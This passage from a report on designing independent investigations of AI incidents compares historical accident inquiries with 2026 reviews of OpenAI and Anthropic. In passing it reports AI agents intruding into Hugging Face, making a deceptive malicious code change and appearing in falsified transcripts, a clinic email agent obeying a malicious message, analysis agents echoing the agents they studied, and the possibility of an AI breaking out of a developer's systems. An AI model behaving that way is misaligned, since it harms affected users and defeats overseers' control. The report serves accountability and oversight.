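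Mahon's defeat did not make Chippindale's probable cause correct. The Privy Council did not test Mahon's account of the cause either, although the judges praised his investigation and wrote that the airline's blunders had cost 257 lives. The disputed words remain in Mahon's report, and according to Lawlink (2020), no court formally set them aside or declared them invalid.

Official status is no better a guide to which account is right. The transport minister tabled Mahon's report in Parliament in August 1999, according to a ministerial statement from that month carried by Scoop. Chippindale's report had been the only official account until then because nobody had tabled Mahon's.

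### Fukushima: four inquiries

The disputes over Fukushima had more causes than the one over Erebus. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and its emergency generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

Four Japanese inquiries reported in 2012. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares them in detail and is the source for most of this table.

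| Inquiry | Who set it up | Evidence | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government committee | The Cabinet of Prime Minister Naoto Kan | Almost 800 interviews; no legal power to compel | It had to judge the government's own response |
| NAIIC, the parliamentary commission | The Diet, Japan's parliament, after pressure from opposition parties | Almost 1,200 people interviewed; could call on parliament's investigative powers | The parties that wanted it were Kan's rivals |
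| Independent commission | Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation (RJIF), a private think tank | More than 300 people interviewed; TEPCO's top executives refused | It had to rely on others for technical evidence |
| TEPCO | The plant's operator | About 600 employees interviewed; its own records | It had to judge itself |

The inquiries were not completely independent. RJIF relied considerably on the government committee's interim report for the technical course of the accident, and Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired NAIIC, had earlier led the RJIF commission for a time. RJIF and NAIIC also worked fast. According to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), the RJIF commission took six months, and NAIIC (2012) finished about six months after its members were appointed.

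### Did the earthquake damage Unit 1?

TEPCO was confident that the essential safety equipment had survived the earthquake and that the tsunami alone had disabled it. The government committee thought this was most likely, and RJIF called earthquake damage unlikely. Only NAIIC insisted that earthquake damage to Unit 1 remained possible. It accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami, which the company could call unexpected, to avoid responsibility for not preparing for an earthquake, which was more foreseeable.

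Part of this disagreement is about the standard of proof, because damage can be unlikely but still possible. Even the government committee did not exclude a small leak before the tsunami. But NAIIC also made specific claims about Unit 1 that were directly relevant to the cause. It suggested that a small crack in a pipe could have let tens of tonnes of cooling water escape over ten hours, enough to damage the core. It argued that one of the unit's two emergency power systems had failed before the tsunami arrived. It also did not believe that the water workers had seen on the fourth floor came from the fuel pool above.

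These disputes were about facts, and radiation had kept the inquiries from inspecting the equipment. Japan's new nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, examined the disputes in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014). To test for a leak, it calculated how the pressure in the containment vessel around the reactor should have changed between the earthquake and the tsunami. The calculated pressure closely matched the recorded pressure when the calculation assumed no leak, but was much too high when it assumed a leak of 0.23 cubic metres an hour, the rate at which the plant's rules required action.

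At that rate, the reactor would have lost only 2.3 tonnes of water in ten hours. Losing even 20 tonnes would have required a leak almost nine times as large. The regulator couldn't exclude a smaller leak than the one it had tested, so NAIIC was right that nobody could rule out a leak altogether. But the evidence counts heavily against a leak before the tsunami that was large enough to fit NAIIC's scenario. The regulator also concluded that such a small leak could not have damaged the core, but this depends on other safety functions, including the power supply, continuing to work, which they did not do after the tsunami.

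The dispute about emergency power began with the timing of the wave. The other inquiries put the second, larger wave at about 15:35, but NAIIC pointed out that this was the time at a gauge 1.5 km offshore. It estimated that the wave reached the sea near the plant at about 15:37, after emergency power system A had failed at 15:35 or 15:36.

The regulator then obtained data from a recorder at the plant, which showed that system A lost voltage between 15:35:59 and 15:36:59. The generator was still producing voltage, so something had disconnected it. Inspectors found no burns or physical damage on the switchgear, but water had reached low contacts that could open the circuit breaker. The panel for system B was harder to flood, which explains why system A failed first. TEPCO's photographs and pump records indicated that the wave reached the site at about 15:36. The regulator concluded that flooding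 had caused the failure. NAIIC had been right to question the time, but the new evidence did not support its explanation.

The regulator also traced the water on the fourth floor to the fuel pool. The earthquake had made the pool slosh over into an overflow chamber, and water had then sprayed out through gaps in the chamber's joints.

The regulator could not resolve other questions, such as the position of two valves in Unit 1's isolation condenser, a backup cooling system, and why operators had shut that system down 11 minutes after it started. TEPCO said the operators were keeping the reactor from cooling too fast, but the operators had told NAIIC that they were checking for a leak.

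The regulator asked the National Diet Library for access to NAIIC's interview records, but the library refused because its disclosure rules did not cover parliamentary investigations. If an inquiry closes without arranging access to its evidence, later inquiries may be unable to resolve a question it raised.

The regulator may have had an interest of its own, because most of its staff came from the agencies it replaced, which NAIIC had accused of deferring to the power companies. But the regulator published the measurements and assumptions behind its leak test, so other engineers can check the calculation without trusting its motives.

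### Did TEPCO mean to withdraw its staff?

On the night of 14–15 March 2011, TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, phoned senior politicians about withdrawing staff from the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Prime Minister Naoto Kan understood that the company wanted to pull everyone out, and refused. The inquiries disagree about whether he prevented a complete withdrawal.

Separating what Shimizu said from what he intended makes the question easier. The government committee found that he did not say explicitly whether anyone would stay. NAIIC blamed a misunderstanding and held Shimizu mainly responsible for it, and TEPCO also blamed poor communication. All three therefore broadly support the finding that his message was unclear.

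Shimizu's intention is harder to establish. TEPCO used 15 pages of its report to deny that it had ever considered a complete withdrawal, and NAIIC found it hard to believe that Kan had prevented one. The government committee and RJIF left the question open, though RJIF doubted TEPCO's account because it was so unusual for Shimizu to call leading politicians in the middle of the night.

The dispute over whether TEPCO planned to abandon the plant is mainly about facts, but it is made worse because TEPCO had a motive to deny such a plan and Kan had a motive to believe he had stopped one. RJIF also had to infer the company's intentions from Shimizu's behaviour because the top executives would not speak to it.

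A record made at the time, such as a written withdrawal plan or an unedited recording of the company's discussions, would be the best evidence. TEPCO drew criticism for heavily editing the limited video it released. It had also hired an expert panel to verify its inquiry, and the panel's chairman admitted that he had not seen the recording of a teleconference with Kan in which the withdrawal came up.

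The regulator's 2014 review dealt with technical questions and did not address this one. On the evidence of the four inquiries, TEPCO's request seems to have been ambiguous, and the company's intention remains unproven. A majority vote among the four reports would not help, because two reached no view and one came from TEPCO itself.

### Was the main cause the wave, the regulator or the culture?

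In its final report in June 2012, TEPCO blamed the accident on a tsunami that it said was larger than anyone could have anticipated. The government committee also faulted TEPCO and the regulators for failing to prepare for a severe accident. It mentioned a "myth of safety", a belief that such accidents could not happen in Japan, but did not explain where the belief came from. RJIF traced it to the promotion of nuclear power since the 1950s. NAIIC emphasised collusion, and concluded that the power companies had in effect captured their regulators.

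The three Fukushima inquiries outside TEPCO differ largely because they stopped tracing causes at different points. Regulators who defer to the industry can help a myth of safety survive, and the myth gives them an excuse for lax supervision. Both NAIIC and RJIF found that officials and companies had avoided safety measures partly for fear of alarming the public. Their explanations lead to different reforms, but a government can adopt both sets.

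The dispute with TEPCO also includes the factual question of whether the company could have foreseen such a wave. RJIF reported that in 2006 a TEPCO engineering department presented a simulation of a larger tsunami than the one assumed for the plant, and that senior managers dismissed it as "academic". This seriously weakens the claim that nobody could have anticipated the danger, though it doesn't prove that the company should have expected the exact wave of 2011.

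In October 2012 TEPCO reversed its position and admitted that it could have prevented the disaster. It had known about necessary safety improvements but feared the political, economic and legal consequences of making them. In the preceding four months, the company had faced public criticism, brought in outside experts to monitor its reforms, and begun seeking approval to restart reactors at another plant, but it had discovered nothing new about the wave.

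This strongly suggests that TEPCO's self-interest had shaped the June report. By October TEPCO also had an interest in appearing to have learned its lesson, so the records from before the accident are better evidence than its confession.

An inquiry's sponsor does not reliably indicate which way the inquiry is biased. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan for most of the nuclear era, feared that Kan's Cabinet would use its inquiry to blame earlier governments. But the government committee hardly discussed the close ties between officials and power companies that had developed under those governments. Readers who assumed that the report would favour Kan's party would have looked for omissions that protected it, and could have missed this one.

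### How far honest teams diverge on the same data

Capable analysts can reach different answers even when their interests, scopes and purposes are the same. Researchers have measured this by giving many teams the same data and the same question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Each team chose its own statistical method. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency in that direction, and nine found no significant relationship. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. The lowest estimate therefore pointed slightly the other way, while the highest meant that the odds of a red card were almost three times as high for dark-skinned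 players. Neither the teams' expertise and prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the spread.

*Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (Breznau et al., 2022) was a larger study, in which 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' 1,253 statistical models, about 25% showed a significant negative effect, 17% a significant positive effect, and 58% no clear effect. Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' analytical decisions in detail, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

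These percentages do not predict how often two accident inquiries will disagree. The teams estimated statistical effects from data someone else had collected, and their questions allowed many defensible methods. Accident investigators can sometimes find decisive physical evidence, like the flooded contacts at Fukushima, which should make their findings more alike, but they also choose their own witnesses and decide how far back to look, which can add to their disagreements. Each study tested only one question, so the teams' results might vary much less or much more on another.

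The comparison fits AI incidents best where investigators estimate a rate or an effect from many transcripts, such as how often agents cheated or whether a change in training made them cheat more. Two teams could disagree only because they defined cheating differently or excluded different runs. Before accusing either team of bias, whoever commissioned the work should ask each to apply the other's definitions and exclusions to the same transcripts. If each team then reproduces the other's result, the disagreement came from their definitions and exclusions.

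## Choosing investigators and securing their independence

The sponsor's identity is a poor guide to how a report will be slanted, so anyone who commissions or relies on an investigation needs to know exactly what the sponsor could influence. An investigator can be independent in some ways but not others. For example, a company may pay an evaluator nothing but still decide which records the evaluator sees.

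### Seven questions to ask about any inquiry

| Question | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the investigators, and who can remove them? | The statute or letter of appointment | The organisation under investigation can end the work |
| Who pays, in money or in kind? | The contract and a list of free services | The work depends on something the company can cut off |
| Who sets the scope? | The terms of reference and every later change | The dates or questions leave out the sponsor's own decisions |
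| Who controls access to the evidence? | A list of requests made and refused | The company picks the sample, and nobody can check how |
| Who may redact, edit or veto the report? | The redaction clause and a log of its use | Readers can't tell that something is missing |
| Who employs the investigators next? | Declarations of interest and limits on later jobs | The investigators hope for more work or access |
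| May staff speak to the investigators freely? | Written protection for witnesses | Staff need a manager's permission, or a manager sits in |

Readers can use a bad answer to one of these questions to work out what to distrust. Findings within a narrow scope may be sound, though incomplete. A conclusion may be correct even if redaction prevents anyone else from checking it. An investigator's hope of future work is most likely to affect tone and close judgement calls, since an outright falsehood would be a much greater risk to their reputation.

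Suppose the vendor of the clinic's email agent hires a security firm to find out how the malicious message got past the filter. The firm may answer correctly and still never ask why the agent could open every patient's file, because the vendor's question didn't cover it.

### Five ways to set up an investigation

| Design | Best case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent safety board | Has its powers, staff and methods ready before the incident | Takes years to build, and its skills can fall behind the technology |
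| Ad hoc commission | Can examine everyone, including regulators and ministers | Starts from nothing, then dissolves, so it can't follow up |
| Regulator | Knows the industry and can order repairs at once | May have to judge its own rules and supervision |
| Evaluator invited by the company | Can start within days, with data no outsider can yet demand | The company can narrow, redact or end the work |
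| Internal review with outside audit | Staff know the system and can see all of it | Auditors check an account that someone else has written |

An outside audit is the weakest of these protections if the auditors see only the evidence the company used for its own account. It is stronger if they can choose some of the records themselves and interview staff without the review team present.

An ad hoc commission's strength depends on the powers it receives. President Obama's commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had a broad remit but could not compel witnesses to testify, because Congress never passed the bill that would have let it.

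The body whose own decisions are least likely to have contributed to the incident should usually lead the investigation. A data protection regulator could reasonably lead on the clinic's leak, but not if it had approved the agent's access to patient files a month earlier. Even then, it could still order the vendor to switch the agent off. If an AI breaks out of a developer's own systems, there may be no regulator with the technical staff to lead, and an invited evaluator may be the only outsider able to start while the evidence is fresh.

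### Using the maker's knowledge: the American party system

Each of these designs must deal with the fact that the people who understand a system best usually work for its maker. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has only a few hundred staff and gets help from such people through what it calls the party system. After an air crash, it brings in organisations that can supply technical experts, typically the aircraft and engine makers, the airline and the pilots' union. The aviation regulator takes part by law. The NTSB does not admit lawyers, insurers or anyone representing people who claim damages.

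The parties' specialists join groups that are each led by an NTSB investigator and cover one subject, such as engines or flight controls. They examine the wreckage, interpret the data and check the group's factual notes for errors. NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and the board's members then vote on the probable cause. A party may submit its own view of the cause for the public file, but it cannot delete anything from the board's report.

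The maker's engineers can save investigators months, and taking part lets them learn of a dangerous fault early enough to fix it before the report comes out. But they have a stake in which facts the group records. RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed the NTSB's system at the end of the 1990s and warned of this conflict of interest, which grows with the potential damages. It recommended that the NTSB make more use of experts with no connection to the parties.

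A dispute with Tesla tested the board's control. In March 2018, a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. During the investigation, Tesla published statements that pointed to the driver's inattention. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for releasing information early, though Tesla said it had withdrawn voluntarily. The NTSB could still demand evidence from Tesla, and its 2020 report cited both Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction.

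The same division of labour would suit AI incidents. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the datasets and what they thought had happened. These interviews resembled the party system's fact-finding stage. But OpenAI had a right to redact the finished report, a right no party to an NTSB investigation has.

### Gander: an independent board that could not agree

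On 12 December 1985 a DC-8 of the American charter airline Arrow Air stopped to refuel at Gander, in Newfoundland, while taking 248 American soldiers home from peacekeeping duty in the Sinai. Moments after take-off the aircraft hit the ground less than a kilometre beyond the runway and burned, killing all 256 people on board.

The Canadian Aviation Safety Board investigated. Parliament had created it the year before, after a judge's inquiry recommended taking accident investigation away from the transport department, which also regulated aviation. The board had its own staff and legal powers, and neither the airline nor the department could edit its reports.

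The physical evidence was poor. The flight recorder was an old model that scratched a few measurements onto metal foil, and the cockpit voice recorder captured no usable conversation. Fire had destroyed much of the aircraft. On the day of the crash, a caller claimed responsibility in the name of Islamic Jihad, but the American and Canadian governments discounted the claim.

The board published its report in December 1988, almost three years after the crash, with its nine members split five to four. The majority could not establish the exact sequence of events, but thought the aircraft had stalled, most probably because of ice on its wings. Freezing precipitation had fallen at Gander during the stop, and the crew had not had the aircraft de-iced. The majority added that a loss of thrust in one engine and a take-off speed too low for the aircraft's weight might have made things worse.

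The four dissenters, who included the aeronautical engineer Les Filotas, rejected this. Ground staff who had worked around the aircraft had not reported ice on the wings, and witnesses had seen a glow on the aircraft before it crashed. The dissenters concluded that a fire in flight had disabled vital systems, and that detonations of unknown origin might have started it.

Both groups drew on the same medical evidence, which showed that many victims had inhaled fumes from a fire. The dissenters took this as a sign of a fire before the impact, while the majority believed that those people had briefly survived the crash.

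The government asked Willard Estey, a retired judge of Canada's Supreme Court, whether to reopen the case. In July 1989 he reported that the evidence did not support the majority's finding of ice and did not support an explosion either. He advised against a new inquiry because he thought it unlikely to find the cause. By then the dispute had badly damaged public confidence in the board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada replaced it in 1990.

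The original board does well on the seven questions. It is weakest on appointments, because the Cabinet chose the members and critics complained that some had political connections and little technical background. But independence couldn't have solved the main problems at Gander, which were that the evidence was thin and the board had no good way to deal with a disagreement about it.

The majority's wording made this worse. The "most probable" cause is the most likely of the candidates, but it may still be unlikely. If investigators gave ice a 40% chance and divided the rest equally among four other explanations, ice would be the most probable cause, but there would be a 60% chance that something else caused the crash. An inquiry that agrees in advance how sure it must be before naming a cause, as the ATSB does, can report "undetermined" without either side having to concede.

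Canada's new law also limited the board to five members and gave the directors of investigations, who are professional staff, exclusive control over how to conduct investigations. Members still decide the findings. This separates two jobs that need different skills and makes it harder for members to fight over a case while investigators are still collecting evidence.

The old board's independence did have one clear benefit, the publication of the dissent. If the airline or the transport department had controlled the report, Canadians might have read only one confident account, that ice on the wings caused the crash.

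### METR's terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR has now worked inside both leading American AI companies. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident together. At Anthropic, METR studied how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR carried out that study.

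| Question | OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI invited METR | Anthropic gave METR access |
| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 in computing credits | No fee; free tokens |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | The pace of AI research, not an incident |
| Access | Six days on site; OpenAI supplied the data | Eleven weeks; extensive internal data |
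| Redaction | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |
| Future work | A further agreement in November | Continuing access |
| Staff | Nine researchers | About fifteen interviews |

### What OpenAI could influence

In practice, the investigators depended on OpenAI for computing capacity. They had to process so much text that OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which it could have refused to do. But OpenAI did not buy the report's conclusions. METR is funded by donations, and its *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could have paid for the credits itself.

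The scope is a more serious limit, because most of what it left out concerns OpenAI's own decisions, including its response. OpenAI also chose the first sample of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and supplied a much fuller set only for the investigators' last visit. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" at that point, as Jackson and Ford report. Even a sample chosen in good faith can mislead investigators about the full record.

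OpenAI could also influence the public report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but do not list these changes.

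Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a subtler pressure in a footnote, which is that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, as few investigators do, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been sharper without the pressure.

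Jackson and Ford object that a company with strong incentives of its own decided who investigated and what they saw. They are right, which is a good reason not to treat the report as a substitute for an inquiry with legal powers. But the report is not a whitewash. OpenAI let it include the finding about falsified transcripts, although that finding is hard to reconcile with the company's own report. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

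The seven questions don't cover a problem with the investigators' tools. Wijk and colleagues read the transcripts mainly by using agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent behind it had been deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of an analysis agent lying but weren't confident they would have noticed one. Investigators who have to use AI should run at least part of the analysis on another developer's model and compare the results.

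### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Their role would include reporting incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work on this basis, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally.

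*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors would have to step aside over some relationships of this kind.

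The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't expel a supervisor who finds something embarrassing. Social ties are harder to assess because the field is small. A rule excluding everyone with a friend at a leading company might exclude most people able to do the work. METR could at least keep staff with close personal ties off the relevant team.

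METR does not seem to have published an investigation of an incident at Anthropic. Its Updates page listed none in late November 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page also omitted the August report on OpenAI.

### When the evidence is secret

In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

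These disclosures let readers see how much they have to take on trust. According to Bot Mutiny, the main public measure, an index of benchmark scores, suggests that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A sceptic could therefore accept all the public numbers and conclude that little has changed. METR based its estimate of about two partly on redacted material. It says much of that material has several plausible interpretations, so other analysts might well have read it differently.

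The amount of redaction varies a good deal between METR's projects. For its August report on OpenAI and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that any omission important to its conclusions was noted in the text. A standard statement of this kind takes little effort and should accompany every such report.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic despite redaction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

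On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of the assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

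Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason to keep information from competitors does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, since the harm White describes comes from disclosure to other developers. Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks, and the committee would need technical help to judge the material. These concerns justify agreeing on a secure reading room and a qualified reader rather than refusing outright.

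In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not require a new agency. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wants more of the evidence to be public from the start. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict is worth less when experts have not agreed on a method, because outsiders can't assume that another competent evaluator would have reached the same one.

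### Whether staff can speak: the dismissals at OpenAI

In late September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

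OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to the October Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company called this a breach of trust and said its own investigation had confirmed it. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers dispute this, and wrote in a joint letter that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) gives more of their side. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an OpenAI computing error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was told he had lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the Associated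 Press, Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

Koch and the other two authors help AI whistleblowers, so they have a position in this dispute, but they also quote OpenAI's explanation. The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation and may have records of disclosures that the researchers do not mention. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting what they did as ordinary work.

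For the next investigation, the effect on witnesses may matter more than who was right. An OpenAI engineer questioned by an outside evaluator can't tell from these accounts which help is permitted and which is misconduct, so the cautious choice is to say as little as possible. Before interviews start, the company should state in writing what staff may discuss, let them speak without a manager present, and promise not to punish them for honest answers within those limits. Someone outside the company should hear complaints that it has broken the promise.

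OpenAI's newer agreements deal with some of this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed up four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, so it has more control over scope than it had in August.

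Apollo's terms on interviews are more restrictive. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The restriction usefully keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, but it would seriously hinder an incident investigation, because the reasons behind a decision often exist only in people's memories. An investigator asking why OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June might have to rely on recollections that the company could decline to confirm.

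Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. Owners who might become rich by selling their firm to the company it assesses have a much larger conflict of interest than any fee would create. A contract could bar such a sale for a fixed period after the assessment.

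### Proposals for a federal investigation board

After the summer's incidents, several people argued that investigations should not depend on a company's invitation. Jackson and Ford quote Cotra's view that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders or share data voluntarily. In September, experts called for a new federal investigative agency, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had already proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled on the NTSB, in the 2010s.

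A board of this kind would improve the answers to most of the seven questions. It would have public funding and set its own scope, and a company could not remove it. There are four main objections.

Few people have the expertise to investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and AI companies pay them far more than a government agency would. Under the party system, a small core of public investigators could direct engineers from the company, which would partly solve this problem. The investigators would still need to know enough to notice when those engineers were steering them. A board could also hire organisations such as METR for particular cases, so that their client would be the board rather than the company.

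The Canadian board took almost three years to report on the Gander crash. METR and Redwood published 44 days after the end of the period they examined, which was still slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks. But a board can publish some of its work before its final report. Air accident investigators normally issue a preliminary account of the facts about a month after a crash, and they can make urgent recommendations before they know the cause.

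Investigators would hold details of unreleased models and unpatched security flaws, which would make them a target for spies and thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A federal board would need much stronger security than a small non-profit can afford. It would also need a legal duty to protect trade secrets and the power to publish what safety requires. Without the power to publish, other companies would ask for redactions like those Anthropic obtained.

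**Capture.** A board that recruits from the industry may come to see incidents as the industry does, and one that answers to the president may go easy on companies the president favours. The closest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021 partly with the NTSB in mind. Its members came from government and private companies, and it could not compel evidence. Its 2024 report still blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese break-in to government email accounts. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed all the members while they were examining Chinese attacks on American telephone companies.

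The board had judged one of the largest technology companies harshly despite having members from industry. But it was vulnerable because it existed by executive order, so a new administration could remove all its members at once. Congress could better protect an AI board by creating it in statute, with fixed, overlapping terms for its members and its own subpoena power.

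## Dividing the work among parallel inquiries

Investigation of the Hugging Face incident continued after the reports of July and August 2026. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), and California's attorney general issued a subpoena (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) adds that a public interest law group had sued OpenAI the day before, and that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. These efforts require many of the same logs and witnesses, and no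 single body has authority over all of them.

### What to agree at the start

Investigators should begin by writing a list of questions and naming, for each one, the inquiry that will lead and any other that will answer it independently. The list also shows any questions that nobody has taken. In July, it could have shown that no outsider was going to ask why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

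One custodian should hold the evidence. After the clinic's leak, the vendor will want to patch its email agent within hours, the privacy regulator will want to see it unpatched, and the police may want the mail server. The custodian copies all the evidence before anyone changes it, records who has used the copy, and gives every inquiry the same material. Under a narrower rule in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later work on the incident's causes.

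The inquiries can also share a chronology, which saves each team from converting the same timestamps. Every entry needs a source, and disputed times should stay marked as disputed. At Fukushima, NAIIC was right to question the accepted time of the second wave. The error might have gone uncorrected if NAIIC had adopted the other inquiries' timeline.

Each team should analyse the causes separately until it has a full draft. If teams discuss causes earlier, they may influence each other towards the same answer, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the answer is right. Once the drafts are complete, the teams should exchange them and try to explain any differences before publishing. METR and Redwood's investigators did not see OpenAI's report in advance, so the two reports were published with conflicting accounts of the agents' records and no explanation of the conflict.

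### One lead body, or deliberate duplication?

A single lead body interviews each witness once, so people have less chance to rehearse or adjust their accounts. It can decide whose tests come first when access to a model is limited. It is also clearly responsible if an important question goes unanswered, whereas five separate inquiries can each assume that another is investigating it.

Duplicating work is useful because a lone investigator's mistakes, and their rules for when to stop looking for causes, may otherwise go unnoticed. If Chippindale's report had been the only one on Erebus, the airline's failure to tell the crew about the new route would have remained a detail in an account of pilot error. But a second inquiry is a useful check only if it could have reached a different answer. RJIF took much of its technical account of Fukushima from the government committee, so their agreement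 on that account adds little evidence that it is correct.

It is usually best to have one lead for collecting evidence and two teams for analysing the questions on which a decision depends. One team can count the clinic's leaked files, but two should work out separately why the agent obeyed the email, because the agent could go back into service with the same weakness if the answer is wrong.

### When a criminal investigation takes precedence

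American law gives the NTSB priority over other federal agencies after an air crash. If the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that an intentional criminal act may have caused the crash, the NTSB hands priority to the FBI but can continue its own investigation. In Europe, a 2010 regulation requires governments to arrange in advance how air safety investigators and prosecutors will share access to the site and the evidence.

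A similar rule would suit AI incidents. Criminal investigators should lead if there is evidence that a person meant to cause the harm, for example by sabotaging a model's training. If the only suspected offence is carelessness, the safety investigation should normally go first, because the same model may still be running elsewhere. Prosecutors would receive a preserved copy of the evidence and could interview witnesses themselves. Criminal investigators should not take the lead merely because an AI agent appeared to intend the harm.

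Legislators can unintentionally spoil a prosecution by granting a witness immunity. In 1987 Congress gave immunity to Oliver North, a White House aide, to get his testimony about secret arms sales to Iran, and prosecutors could not use that testimony against him. A jury convicted him in 1989. An appeals court set the verdict aside the next year because trial witnesses might have drawn on his televised testimony, although prosecutors had sealed much of their own evidence before he spoke. A committee that wants to compel AI company staff to testify should speak to prosecutors before it offers immunity.

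### Protecting what witnesses say

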